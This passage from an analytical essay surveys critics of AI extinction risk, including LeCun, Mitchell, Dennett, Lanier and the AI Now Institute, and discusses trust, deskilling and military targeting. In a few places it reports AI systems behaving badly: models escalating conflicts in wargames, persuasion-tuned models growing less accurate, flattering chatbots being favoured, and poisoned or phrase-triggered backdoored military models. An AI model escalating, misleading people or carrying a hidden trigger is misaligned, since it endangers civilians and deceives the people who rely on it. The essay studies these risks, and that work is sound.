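The other reason is that engineers will design the objectives and guardrails and improve them by trial and error, as they did with jet engines. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that a badly behaved robot would show its faults on small jobs. But in LeCun's design, the designers can fix only the penalty for endangering a person, and the machine still has to learn to recognise people and danger. If it fails to recognise either, the penalty never applies. Even a permanent guardrail therefore depends on learned perception, the kind of component that has failed unpredictably in today's systems.

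LeCun is calm about extinction for two reasons, which apply to different machines. He thinks language models pose no such risk because they are too limited, and that their successors will pose none because engineers will give them safe objectives. If language models turn out to be much more capable than he expects, the second reason doesn't help, because they have no built-in objectives of the kind he proposes and, by his own account, nobody can control them reliably. Someone who accepts his view that language models are hard to control, but not his forecast that they will stay limited, has more reason to be afraid than someone who rejects both.

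LeCun could reply, correctly, that AI systems would have to become vastly more capable before extinction was a serious prospect. But we can't infer from a claim about human-level intelligence how much damage a program can do without it, since even computer worms, which have no intelligence, do damage.

### Who controls the assistants

LeCun does accept one catastrophic danger, that "a small number of companies will control AI". In October 2023 he told Max Tegmark, the physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, that this would happen if Tegmark's "fear-mongering campaigns" succeeded, and that both of them would regard it as a catastrophe. He accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of lobbying for rules that would shut out competitors.

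LeCun expects that people will soon get most of their information through AI assistants. Whoever trains the assistants will then influence what everyone reads, which languages and customs the assistants know well, and which opinions sound normal. He thinks a democracy will need many assistants for the same reason it needs many newspapers with different owners and biases. In his view, two or three companies in California couldn't represent all the world's cultures even if they tried.

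LeCun's remedy is open models, which Narayanan and Kapoor support mainly as a form of resilience. His reasons are more cultural and political. A university in Senegal can adapt an open model to Wolof, and a newspaper can build an assistant with its own editorial line, without paying the billions of dollars it might cost to train a leading model from scratch. This proposal is also easier to carry out than creating a new international body.

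Even a large number of free open models may not reduce the dominance of two or three companies, because most people use whatever assistant comes with their phone or search engine. Developers also depend on some rich company continuing to give its best models away, and the company can stop with the next version. And once somebody has released a model that helps with biological weapons, nobody can take it back. LeCun has answered that language models tell people little they couldn't find with a search engine. That part of his case for openness depends on his technical forecast, and it has the same weakness as Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with the internet.

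LeCun's warning doesn't depend on language models reaching human-level intelligence, only on people finding them useful enough to consult every day. The gains of 2026 therefore strengthen it. Hackenburg and colleagues found that an assistant persuaded better than champion debaters, and such an assistant is more useful to anyone who wants to influence a population. If a few firms or a government gained that influence permanently, it would count as an existential catastrophe on Bales's definition, though LeCun doesn't describe it that way.

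LeCun, like the executives he criticises, has a stake in this argument. For years he was chief AI scientist at Meta, which gave away its Llama models and gained from the goodwill and free work of outside developers. According to El Destape's *Está delirando*, he told Fortune that big firms might shape regulation to protect themselves from new competitors, and he now runs one such competitor. People can at least check his claims about lobbying against the records that lobbying leaves.

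### Mitchell and the Munk Debate

LeCun and Mitchell argued on the same side at a Munk Debate, part of a Canadian series of public debates, in Toronto on 22 June 2023. They opposed the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and Bengio and Tegmark supported it. Audience support for the motion fell from 67 per cent before the debate to 64 per cent afterwards, and the organisers declared LeCun and Mitchell the winners for changing more minds. A three-point shift in one hall isn't evidence about AI, and most of the audience still thought the threat was real.

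Mitchell had developed one of her main arguments in a 2019 newspaper article about the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Russell had imagined a superintelligent machine that is asked to bring carbon dioxide back to its old level, and does so by getting rid of people. Mitchell found this incoherent, because a machine able to outwit all of humanity would have to know a great deal about people, including that those who ask for less carbon dioxide don't want to be killed. She thinks engineers can't increase a machine's intelligence separately from its common sense, and that in people intelligence is bound up with goals, values, emotions and a body.

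The usual objection is that a machine could understand what people meant and have no reason to care, just as a con artist understands his victim's wishes very well. Mitchell's argument is strong against the literal-minded machine in Russell's example, but much weaker against one that acquires different aims during training. She could reply that understanding and caring about others developed together in every intelligent creature we know, but we know of very few such creatures, and all of them evolved.

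She also objected to the way people argue that AI could cause extinction. In 2023 campaigners were repeating that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. Mitchell traced the claim to a survey that most of the contacted researchers hadn't answered, and to a question that only some respondents were asked. She was right that the survey couldn't support a statement about half of all AI researchers. Her criticism shows that nobody had measured expert opinion well, but not that the risk is low.

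In Toronto, Mitchell acknowledged harms from AI such as bias, disinformation and misuse, but denied that they added up to an existential threat. She also worried that talk of extinction would draw attention away from these harms.

### Trusting machines that understand too little

Of the dangers of AI, Mitchell has written most consistently about misplaced trust. In her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, she says that in the short term she is most worried about people giving AI systems too much autonomy without knowing their limitations. She quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who joked that people fear computers will become too smart and take over the world, when the real problem is that they are too stupid and have already taken it over.

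Mitchell's experiments are meant to test how much a system understands when it performs well. In one, she and Martha Lewis used letter puzzles. If "abc" changes to "abd", what should "ijk" change to? Most people say "ijl", because the last letter moves forward by one. OpenAI's GPT models did well on these puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell then presented reordered alphabets and asked the same kind of question. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models did much worse. A system that had grasped the idea of "the next letter" should have solved these puzzles too, so Lewis and Mitchell suspected that the models were relying on patterns from familiar text.

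The psychologist Taylor Webb and colleagues disputed this. They argued that the altered puzzles required the model to count along an unfamiliar list, which language models are bad at for mundane reasons, and that GPT-4 solved them about as well as people once it could write and run code. That is a reasonable defence of the model's reasoning, but the result is still worrying for someone deciding whether to rely on the model, because it looked competent on the standard test and then failed on a slightly altered version.

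Marcus and Mitchell both worry about unreliable systems, but Marcus mostly worries about what a system has access to, while Mitchell worries about how people form beliefs about it. When a person can explain a tax rule clearly, we assume that she can apply it to an odd case. That is usually a safe inference with people, but less so with a language model. An official who uses one to assess benefit claims may try it on fifty ordinary cases and not realise that it gets an unusual one wrong, because he is judging it as he would judge a colleague.

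Mitchell returned to this in a 2024 column for the journal Science about metaphors for AI. People who think of a language model as a mind are inclined to trust it, argue with it and fear its plans, while those who think of it as something like a library or encyclopaedia they can talk to ask who wrote the contents and whether they are correct. The metaphor affects which risks people notice, though she doesn't claim it can settle what the systems are.

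Mitchell hasn't estimated how large the harm could be. One official who trusts a chatbot too much makes some unfair decisions. If thousands of hospitals, banks and ministries trust the same model too much, a single blind spot could affect a whole country at once. Her argument doesn't rule that out, and it would fit the definition of a catastrophe even if the model had no goals of its own.

Mitchell's view of extinction risk depends only partly on a technical forecast. In 2023 she could say that machines were nowhere near the general intelligence that extinction scenarios require, but that reply is weaker after three years of rapid progress. Her argument that intelligence and common sense go together isn't a forecast, so better benchmark scores don't affect it.

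The worry about trust does depend on the technology, since it would disappear if the systems understood as much as they appear to. The letter puzzles tested GPT-3 and GPT-4, which companies have since replaced, so they are poor evidence about the models of 2026. Whether better models reduce the danger depends on whether their understanding grows faster than people's confidence in them. Researchers could measure this by asking doctors or officials to predict which cases a model will get wrong, and repeating the test with each new generation of models. If the predictions improved, the danger Mitchell fears would be shrinking.

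## Critics who fear for human knowledge and trust

Emily Bender warns about the "information ecosystem", and Yann LeCun warns about a few companies controlling what people read. Both warnings concern a society's shared knowledge. Several scholars in philosophy and the social sciences think damage to this knowledge is AI's main danger, but they disagree about whether it could bring down a civilisation.

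### A technology like print, markets and bureaucracy

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argue that it is a mistake to think of language models as intelligent agents.

Farrell and colleagues use "cultural technology" to mean a technology, such as writing, print or internet search, that lets people use what other people know. A social technology coordinates large numbers of people by condensing information. If frost kills part of Brazil's coffee crop, for example, the price rises and a café owner in Oslo orders less, even if she never hears about the frost. Government statistics condense information about a whole country. Farrell and colleagues call these summaries "lossy" because they leave out so much that nobody could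 reconstruct the original from them.

Farrell and colleagues think language models do both jobs for written culture. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter draws on letters by thousands of earlier applicants, and on the judgement of the workers who rated the model's answers during training. The chatbot presents all this in the voice of a single character, which Farrell and colleagues compare to Peter Rabbit.

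These critics argue that language models are not agents, because people and animals perceive a changing world, revise their beliefs about it and invent new goals, whereas a model estimates which words are likely to come next. They don't expect bigger models to differ, though they accept that another kind of machine might eventually have these abilities. Shalizi (2025) calls the view "Gopnikism" and describes language models as "a new form of information retrieval". Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, repeat that it is a "category error" to see the models as self-motivated agents in the making.

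This part of the argument looks weaker now that companies put models inside programs that work on a task for hours, run code and check the results, which no library catalogue does. But Farrell and colleagues' predictions about culture don't depend on it. If most of what people read passes through a handful of models, it matters how those models condense it, whether or not some of them can also carry out tasks.

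### Diversity, ownership and institutions

Farrell and colleagues worry about diversity because of how models learn. A model is most accurate about situations that are common in its training data and least accurate about rare or new ones. Someone who asks it how to run a meeting will therefore get something close to the usual advice, and if millions of people ask, meetings may become more alike. They recall that Max Weber feared markets and bureaucracies would make life uniform, while John Stuart Mill hoped that trade would expose people to different ways of living. They think AI could have either effect. Engineers could encourage diversity, for example, by building several models with different perspectives and having them debate each other.

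Evans has since looked for this effect in science with Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and Yong Li. Their analysis of 41.3 million research papers, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Nature, January 2026), found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But the range of topics that scientists as a whole studied shrank by 4.6 per cent, apparently because AI users concentrated on topics that already had plenty of data. The study covers many kinds of machine learning, so it is limited evidence about chatbots in particular, and ambitious scientists may have been quicker to adopt AI. It is still a good example of a tool that helps its individual users while slightly narrowing what everyone learns.

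Farrell and colleagues also expect a conflict over money. Writers and publishers need each other, but each would like the other to cost less. AI companies make the conflict worse because a few of them own systems that can process nearly everything anyone has written. If a chatbot uses a local reporter's work to answer a reader's question, the reader may never visit the newspaper, and eventually there may be no local reporter whose work the chatbot can use.

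Earlier societies built institutions to deal with such problems, including editors, peer review and libel law for print, and deposit insurance and the Securities and Exchange Commission for finance. Farrell and colleagues stress that these took sustained effort and worked unevenly. They don't mention that some of these institutions followed a disaster. Congress created federal deposit insurance in 1933, after about 9,000 American banks had failed.

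### Catastrophes among the precedents

Farrell and colleagues write about misinformation, inequality and uniformity, but never say that language models could cause a catastrophe. They think talk of superintelligence distracts people from real problems. But they also think that calling the models cultural technologies should make us expect larger effects from them, and some of the precedents they cite were catastrophic.

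They say better printing helped cause the French Revolution, which led to more than twenty years of war and millions of deaths. They also say central banks helped cause the 2008 financial crisis by reducing the economy to a few key variables and paying little attention to housing. Market prices leave out the harm done by carbon emissions. They cite the anthropologist James Scott's idea that states manage complicated societies by simplifying them. Much of Scott's work is about the disasters that followed when officials believed their own simplifications.

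China's Great Leap Forward is probably the clearest case. Around 1958, local officials reported enormous, false harvests because they were afraid to tell the truth. The state took its share of grain based on those reports, leaving villages with too little to eat, and tens of millions of people died. This happened without an intelligent machine. A system for summarising information had stopped reflecting the world, and the people in charge kept acting on it.

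Officials lied because honesty was dangerous, so terror mattered at least as much as bad statistics. Most countries with statistical offices have never had such a famine. The economist Amartya Sen argued that no functioning democracy with a fairly free press has had one, because newspapers and opposition politicians would expose the failure before it went that far. If Sen is right, a false AI summary does limited harm when somebody can check it and say so, and the greatest danger from AI in this area is that it could weaken the press and the other institutions that catch a government's mistakes.

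The history of print, markets and bureaucracies shows that a technology without a mind can contribute to mass death, but not how likely that is. These technologies also fed, taught and enriched billions of people. Farrell and colleagues could reasonably say that the good outcomes were more common, but they have no reason to rule out the worst ones.

### Lanier on losing touch with each other

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who helped to pioneer virtual reality, is more willing to say how bad things could get. According to UnHerd, he has worked at Microsoft since 2006. In his April 2023 essay for The New Yorker, *There Is No A.I.*, he asked readers to stop mythologising the technology. He thinks we should see AI "as a tool, not a creature", because people who believe it is a creature will use it badly. Lanier describes GPT-4 as something like a bigger Wikipedia that combines its contents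 statistically. According to TechCentral.ie's summary of his view, the main difference is that GPT-4's contributors are harder to see and mostly didn't volunteer.

Lanier (2023) writes that companies could use AI to toy with people as they used earlier digital technologies, so it is "not unreasonable to fear extinction as a possible result". In an interview quoted in Futurism's *Insanity Nexus*, he says the danger is that people will use technology "to become mutually unintelligible or to become insane", and will no longer understand enough to survive.

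Lanier doesn't explain how people's failure to understand each other would kill them. The loss of understanding is best seen as making other dangers worse. People might die in a pandemic if half of them believed the vaccine was a plot, or in a war that began because neither government could tell whether a video of an attack was real. The loss would have to affect nearly every society at once to threaten the species, and Lanier gives no reason to expect that, so his argument supports a fear of catastrophe much better than a fear of extinction.

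Lanier's remedy is "data dignity", under which AI companies would trace each output back to the people whose work most influenced it, name those who want credit, and perhaps pay them. This would help readers judge an answer, since they could see whether a piece of medical advice came mainly from a cancer clinic or a herb seller. The payments could be small, since $10 billion a year shared equally among a billion people would give each of them $10. Tracing is also technically difficult when millions of documents have each slightly affected an answer. And crediting everyone who helped to train a model would not stop a propagandist from using it.

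### Vallor on giving up judgement

The philosopher Shannon Vallor worries about what people stop doing for themselves when they rely on AI. In *The AI Mirror* (2024), she compares language models to mirrors because they reflect human thought without thinking. They also reflect it selectively, since the writing they learned from overrepresents some people and all comes from the past. Vallor thinks this makes AI a poor guide to problems such as climate change, which may require people to change their values and habits.

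Vallor borrows Aristotle's idea that good judgement comes from practice. A manager learns to be fair by making hard decisions about employees and living with the results. If software ranks the employees and she only approves the list, she gets no practice. She may be unable to tell when the list is unfair, and she will have nothing to teach her successor about fairness. Vallor calls this loss moral deskilling.

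There is some evidence for deskilling in medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In examinations done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The study was not randomised, and the doctors may have been busier in the later period. But a fall of about a fifth in three months is large, if the AI caused it.

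Spotting a growth is a visual skill, whereas Vallor is mainly concerned with moral and political judgement, which is much harder to measure. In a 2025 survey of 319 office workers by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, people who had more confidence in AI reported thinking less critically about its work. Because the survey relied on workers' impressions of their own thinking, it is weak evidence that anyone's judgement got worse.

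Vallor calls the danger existential in the sense existentialist philosophers used. They held that people have to decide for themselves what to become, and she fears that we will hand this task to machines that can only repeat what we have been. Her fear would fit the usual definition of existential risk only if the loss were permanent. That seems unlikely while some people keep practising the skills involved, because doctors can retrain and managers can take back decisions. Permanent loss becomes more plausible if a skill disappears, since somebody would then have to reinvent it without a teacher.

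### Dennett on counterfeit people

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett, who died in April 2024, gave the strongest warning. In a 2023 Atlantic essay, quoted at length in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, he called AI systems that pass for human "counterfeit people" and "the most dangerous artifacts in human history". He compared making them to counterfeiting money, which governments have always punished severely because it undermines the trust that trade depends on. He wanted to outlaw both making counterfeit people and passing them along.

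Dennett modeled his enforcement proposal on the EURion constellation, a pattern of small rings on banknotes that stops many photocopiers from copying them. AI companies would put a similar mark in everything their systems produce, and phones and computers would warn users when they detected it. He wanted "horrific penalties" for anyone who removed the mark, and wanted companies to be liable for misuse of their products.

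He was right that machines can pass for people. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had participants chat by text for five minutes with a person and an AI system at the same time, then say which was the person. When the experimenters told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a human character, participants chose it over the real person 73 per cent of the time.

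Dennett expected people to stop trusting each other. In Tufts Now's *Daniel Dennett’s Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI* (2023), he said that losing trust "could destroy civilization", and he ranked this above job losses and changes in warfare. He thought voters who couldn't tell whom to believe would either follow whoever manipulated them best or stop paying attention.

Dennett's other fear was that the software would evolve. Evolution needs copying, variation and some copies that spread better than others, and software can have all three. He compared AI to animals. Farmers keep cattle useful by controlling how they breed, but nobody controls the breeding of rats, which live off people without serving them. He thought software like the rats already existed.

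Dennett overstated what AI could do in 2023. As evidence, he cited the CAPTCHA story that Marcus had also used and described GPT-4 as having escaped its testers' control, but the testers had set the task and helped the model. Large models also need expensive computers, so they can't spread like rats. But a milder form of his argument works well. Companies keep the versions of a chatbot that users return to and drop the others, so flattering chatbots may win out even if nobody sets out to build one.

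The political theorist Eric Schliesser, who commented on a draft of Dennett's essay, doubts its comparison with money. In *Counterfeit digital persons* (2023), he argues that forged coins mainly hurt the king, by weakening his control over taxes and payments, and sometimes helped trade when real coins were scarce. Parliaments later abolished the death penalty for forgery, and he suspects they had learned that a large, varied society can survive some fakes. People also have defences that Dennett neglected, such as two-factor verification, passport checks and meeting in person.

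Schliesser worries about fake people, but he also worries about the measures used against them. A government determined to identify every fake person would have to identify every real one, and could build a surveillance state in the process. This is a serious objection to Dennett's penalties, but a weaker one to his watermark, which identifies machines rather than people. However, anyone can download an open model and remove the watermark, and a forger who does so benefits from other people's belief that unmarked text is human.

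### Why Dennett is only a partial deflationist

The Center for AI Safety lists the philosopher Daniel Dennett as a signatory of its *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence warning about extinction, and says it verified signatories by email or personal contact. Yet in The Spectator's *Daniel Dennett’s last interview* (2024), he answered "Yawn!" to the idea of AI becoming conscious, taking over the world and enslaving us. He then repeated that losing trust could be "the end of civilisation".

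He could hold both views because the statement doesn't mention consciousness or takeover. But he didn't explain in either interview how the end of civilisation would lead to extinction, so his signature shows only that he took extinction seriously, not that he had a particular route to it in mind.

Dennett's theory of mind also kept him from dismissing AI as mindless. He distinguished three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. We can work through the physics of its circuits, or we can study its program. It is usually much easier to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, and to ask what a sensible player would do next. Dennett called this third method the intentional stance, and he called anything it predicts well an intentional system. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, quotes him as saying that some computers "undeniably" are intentional systems, whatever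 we decide about their consciousness.

Critics often took this to mean that goals are a convenient fiction. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity. Nobody can find a centre of gravity by cutting an object open, but engineers use it to work out whether a crane will topple, and Dennett thought its usefulness was reason enough to call it real. On this view, a chess program has goals in much the same way a person does, though a person's are far richer. He was deflating a certain picture of human minds as well as machine minds.

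Some readers of Daily Nous thought this was a problem for Dennett, and asked what makes a chatbot counterfeit if it is useful to treat it as having beliefs. Others replied that he called chatbots counterfeit people, not counterfeit believers. Schliesser explains the difference by saying that being a person is a moral and legal status. Every person is an intentional system, but an intentional system needn't be a person. A chatbot could have goals without having a vote, just as a corporation can own a house but can't marry.

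Dennett was a deflationist about machine persons and found stories of conscious machines boring, but he can't be counted as a deflationist about goals. Someone who denies that AI has any goals can dismiss fears of takeover on that ground alone. Dennett had to argue case by case that particular systems lack the abilities or the aims that takeover would require.

### The evidence so far

If Lanier and Dennett are right, shared information should be getting worse and people should be trusting it less. The evidence that information is getting worse is fairly strong. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a study in which journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries checked about 3,000 answers that leading AI assistants gave to news questions. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers and major errors of fact in 20 per cent. Broadcasters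 compete with these assistants, so they have a reason to judge them strictly, but even half that error rate would be poor for a news service.

The marketing firm Graphite estimated that AI was writing about half of new English-language articles on the web by late 2024, after running a detection program on 65,000 articles published between 2020 and 2025. The share then levelled off, and people still wrote most of the articles that ranked well in Google searches. Detection programs make mistakes, and the number of articles is a poor guide to how many people read them.

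People who build AI to win arguments may also spread falsehoods without intending to. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose 2026 preprint found that AI out-persuaded champion debaters, published an earlier study in Science in December 2025. They had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, and checked more than 466,000 of the models' factual claims. The methods that made models more persuasive, such as special training, also tended to make them less accurate.

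The evidence that trust is collapsing is much weaker. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* for 2025, which surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 countries and territories, found that 40 per cent trusted most news most of the time, the same share as in the two previous years. But only 7 per cent used chatbots for news each week, so the survey may have come too early to show any effect on trust.

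In an experiment reported in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) showed a random group of readers of the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung how hard it is to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. These readers then trusted the news, including the Süddeutsche Zeitung, slightly less, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. But they visited the newspaper's website 2.5 per cent more often in the following days, and slightly more of them still subscribed five months later.

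Dennett expected counterfeits to make people stop trusting, but these readers relied more on a source they already knew. The effects were small, however, and the readers already had a good newspaper. Someone whose local paper has closed has no comparable source, and a government that controls the newspapers could use the fear of fakes to discredit everyone else.

None of these studies shows harm anywhere near a catastrophic scale. They measure wrong answers, opinions and reading habits, and the changes in trust they find are small. This is evidence against Dennett's claim that a collapse was imminent in 2023. It is weaker evidence against the argument from Sen, because a country can manage with a damaged press for years before a war or an epidemic in which it badly needs a good one. To test that argument, researchers would have to compare how quickly countries notice and correct official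 mistakes as their citizens come to rely more on AI for news.

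## The AI Now Institute: unreliable models in war and nuclear power

The AI Now Institute, a research group that Meredith Whittaker co-founded in 2017, studies uses of AI in which a wrong answer could kill people the same day. The damage to knowledge and trust that worried Daniel Dennett and Jaron Lanier would probably take years to kill anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their analysis, but it is one of AI Now's main subjects.

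The institute's chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, is a safety engineer who worked on nuclear and aviation systems before she joined OpenAI. In *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, an August 2026 interview with Democracy Now!, she said that AI "only does what we tell it to do". Like Bender and Gebru, she thinks that talk of models' intentions helps companies avoid blame. She also thinks these models are unreliable products that are helping armies kill civilians.

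### Why they object to the focus on bioweapons

In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West (AI Now's co-executive director) and Whittaker argue that policymakers have concentrated on the wrong military danger. Most of the debate has been about whether general-purpose models could help somebody build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, which Khlaaf and colleagues call hypothetical. Armed forces, meanwhile, already use AI for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance, that is, to find out what is happening in a war and choose what to attack. When the paper came out, Whittaker wrote that the focus on bioweapons was "warping policy".

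This complaint has some support in the rules of the time. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report on models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, the figure California later used. Almost no model had reached that threshold when Khlaaf and colleagues were writing. A small program that only picks out vehicles in drone video could contribute to more deaths than any chatbot, but it would fall far below the threshold.

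Khlaaf and colleagues also think it is futile to keep a model's weights secret, because an attacker can query the model through its public interface and use the answers to recover training data or copy its behaviour. This overstates the case, since one of the attacks they cite recovered only the last layer of a commercial model, much less than a thief with the complete weights would have.

Armies are already using AI to choose targets, which is a good reason to regulate targeting now, but that doesn't show which danger is larger. An engineered pandemic could kill more people than decades of mistaken air strikes, so a government that took Whittaker's advice would still need a policy on bioweapons.

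### How personal data reaches a target list

Companies record where people go, what they search for and whom they know, mainly to sell advertising. Data brokers buy and resell some of these records, and AI developers collect more personal data from public websites to train their models. Khlaaf and colleagues argue that an army can use such a model to identify people and decide whether to treat them as enemies. They cite a case in which somebody connected a face-recognition service to a language model, which inferred strangers' names and jobs from their pictures.

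Their main precedent is Israel's war in Gaza, where the army used programs called Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy. *Virtual Intelligence and the Kill Chain*, a Substack essay, recounts an April 2024 report on Lavender by the Israeli magazine +972. According to the report, Lavender had listed about 37,000 men as suspected militants, and officers often spent around 20 seconds checking a name, although they knew the program was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. If that error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the men were on it by mistake. The Israeli army denied having a kill list and said its analysts check each target independently.

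Khlaaf and colleagues acknowledge that none of the three programs is a general-purpose model, but Khlaaf told Democracy Now! about a case that did involve one. According to an Associated Press investigation, Israeli forces used language models to translate intercepted Arabic, and people ended up on a target list because a model confused the words for "payment" and "payload". Somebody noticed the mistake in time. The case shows that the models make dangerous errors and that human checks can catch them.

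The part of the argument about advertising data has less evidence behind it. Khlaaf and colleagues don't document an air strike that used advertising data by way of a commercial model. Their proposal to remove personal data from training would block only that route, because an army can also buy the records directly from a broker.

Their warning about sabotage is stronger. Developers train general-purpose models on huge numbers of web pages, and an enemy can plant misleading text on some of those pages. An enemy could also make a model behave normally until a particular phrase appears in its input. Military suppliers normally have to document every component so that inspectors can trace faults, but nobody can do this for a model trained on billions of sentences. Khlaaf and colleagues therefore suggest keeping military models separate from commercial ones, though they admit a separate model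 would still make mistakes.

### How safe is safe enough?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) want AI to meet a standard from nuclear engineering, and in particular from Chauncey Starr, who pioneered the numerical study of risk in the 1960s. Engineers specify what the system will be used for, identify what could go wrong, and get society's agreement on how often a failure is tolerable. Then they have to produce evidence that the system fails no more often than that. The table here shows a common scale for such targets from the paper, with the arithmetic added in the last column.

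| Safety integrity level | Chance of failure per use | Expected failures in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 1% to 10% | 100 to 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 10 to 100 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1 to 10 |
| 4 (highest) | 0.001% to 0.01% | 0.1 to 1 |

A system with an error rate of 1 in 100, on the border between levels 1 and 2, should make about 100 errors in 10,000 uses. If the errors are independent, the actual number will usually be between 80 and 120. If they have a common cause, they may cluster. For example, a model that misreads one dialect could make most of its errors about people from the same few villages.

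A 1% error rate would be a nuisance in meeting summaries, but over 10,000 air strikes it could kill hundreds of people. Khlaaf and Myers West therefore think it is meaningless to call a general-purpose model safe. They point out that aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design for particular conditions, and that nobody has a test for vehicles in general. A high score on general benchmarks is little help to a commander in estimating how often a model will confuse a lorry with a rocket launcher.

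Engineers devised this scale for protective equipment such as an emergency valve, which operates only when something has gone wrong. If a plant has one emergency a year and the valve fails 1 time in 100, the plant should have an accident about once a century. A targeting program works constantly, so the scale doesn't apply to it directly, but the principle of setting a tolerable failure rate for each use still applies.

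An accuracy figure can also mislead people who don't know how a program will be used. Suppose a city has a million adults, 30,000 of them fighters, and a program classifies 95 per cent of fighters and 95 per cent of civilians correctly. Its makers could truthfully call it 95 per cent accurate, but it will flag 28,500 fighters and 48,500 civilians, so nearly two thirds of the people it flags will be civilians.

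Khlaaf told Democracy Now! that military AI is 30 to 60 per cent reliable, and that using it is "not really different from indiscriminate targeting". She didn't say which tasks the figures came from. In the imaginary city, names picked at random would be right 3 per cent of the time, so a list that was 60 per cent right would be far from random, though still indefensible as a list of people to kill.

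### People in charge

American commanders reply that AI only advises. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US war effort against Iran in 2026, said that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* reports the same position from other commanders. The "kill chain" is the sequence of steps from finding a target to hitting it. In the usual terms, which DiNapoli (2026) explains in *The End of the Loop*, a person "in the loop" takes part directly, a person "on the loop" oversees a process that otherwise runs by itself, and a person "off the loop" is absent.

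Khlaaf thinks that keeping a person in the loop often makes little difference because of automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it. Having little time makes checking harder. *Virtual Intelligence and the Kill Chain* says that 20 intelligence analysts now do work that once took 2,000, producing more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. If all 20 worked on targets for 12 hours, each target would get about 14 minutes of an analyst's time, compared with 24 hours from a staff of 2,000.

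Fecteau, an American lieutenant colonel who works with AI, shares this worry. In *Why the first AI war is still a human struggle*, he says that people remain in the loop, but he fears that they increasingly "validate model logic rather than independently challenge it".

The Iran war hasn't settled the dispute. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* reports more than 1,700 civilian deaths and a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. At that pace, an error rate of 1 in 100 would mean ten errors an hour, though not every tactical decision is a strike. On 28 February 2026 a missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab and killed around 160 people. According to Khlaaf, the US government has confirmed that it used Anthropic's Claude for targeting, through Maven, a system run by the software company Palantir. But she says it is unclear whether AI had anything to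 do with Minab. It would be wrong to count Minab as evidence against AI until somebody establishes what happened.

*V-2 Rockets, Teslas, and Iran*, another Substack essay, argues that AI might prevent the next Minab. Overworked analysts with out-of-date intelligence also kill civilians, and people may make more mistakes than AI. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human error as the standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. But a commander choosing between an analyst and a program needs to compare the two, and civilians would benefit if the program made fewer mistakes. The comparison should cover the total number of people killed by mistake, since an army that finds targets faster will probably attack more of them, much as Marcus's hospitals made more mistakes when they used a better model more often.

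Outsiders can't easily judge how well armies test these systems, because the tests and results are usually secret. Khlaaf and Myers West say the Pentagon didn't apply its long-standing safety standards for weapons to general-purpose models, and instead followed a review of generative AI by creating a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation". *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes a 2026 US strategy that also favours speed. Under it, officials who control budgets can review any military exercise that doesn't include AI. RUSI adds that many military uses are as ordinary as scheduling maintenance, and Khlaaf's objections are much weaker for those uses.

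One of the military's AI suppliers agrees with part of AI Now's case. Anthropic announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and Claude became the first AI model approved for classified military networks, according to France 24's *Streamlining the kill chain* (2026). Days before the attacks on Iran, the company refused the Pentagon's demand for "unrestricted" access because it wanted to keep its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei wrote that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". A company has little reason to criticise its own product to a large customer, so his statement is better evidence of unreliability than a critic's opinion.

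Some weapons may already operate without human control. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), a Ukrainian drone developer claims that drones selected and killed targets with no human oversight during a test. Ukraine hasn't confirmed the claim, and its official policy forbids AI in the final stage of an interception.

### Could a bad recommendation start a larger war?

So far the harm AI Now describes consists of many separate strikes, each of which might kill a family or the people in a school. Khlaaf and colleagues also warn that AI could escalate a conflict, especially between countries with nuclear weapons. They cite an experiment in which commercial language models played the leaders of invented countries. The models often escalated, in ways that were hard to predict.

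The models in that experiment were playing a game, and a real leader would have other advice. American policy, which DiNapoli quotes, also requires human involvement in any decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons, including the steps that inform the president. But if a language model summarised the warnings that reached the president, officials could follow this policy and still pass on an unnoticed mistake. This is the most plausible way for an unreliable adviser to cause millions of deaths, and it could happen even if the model had no goals. Several people would have to believe the same false summary during a crisis, and nobody has good evidence of how likely that is.

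### AI in nuclear licensing

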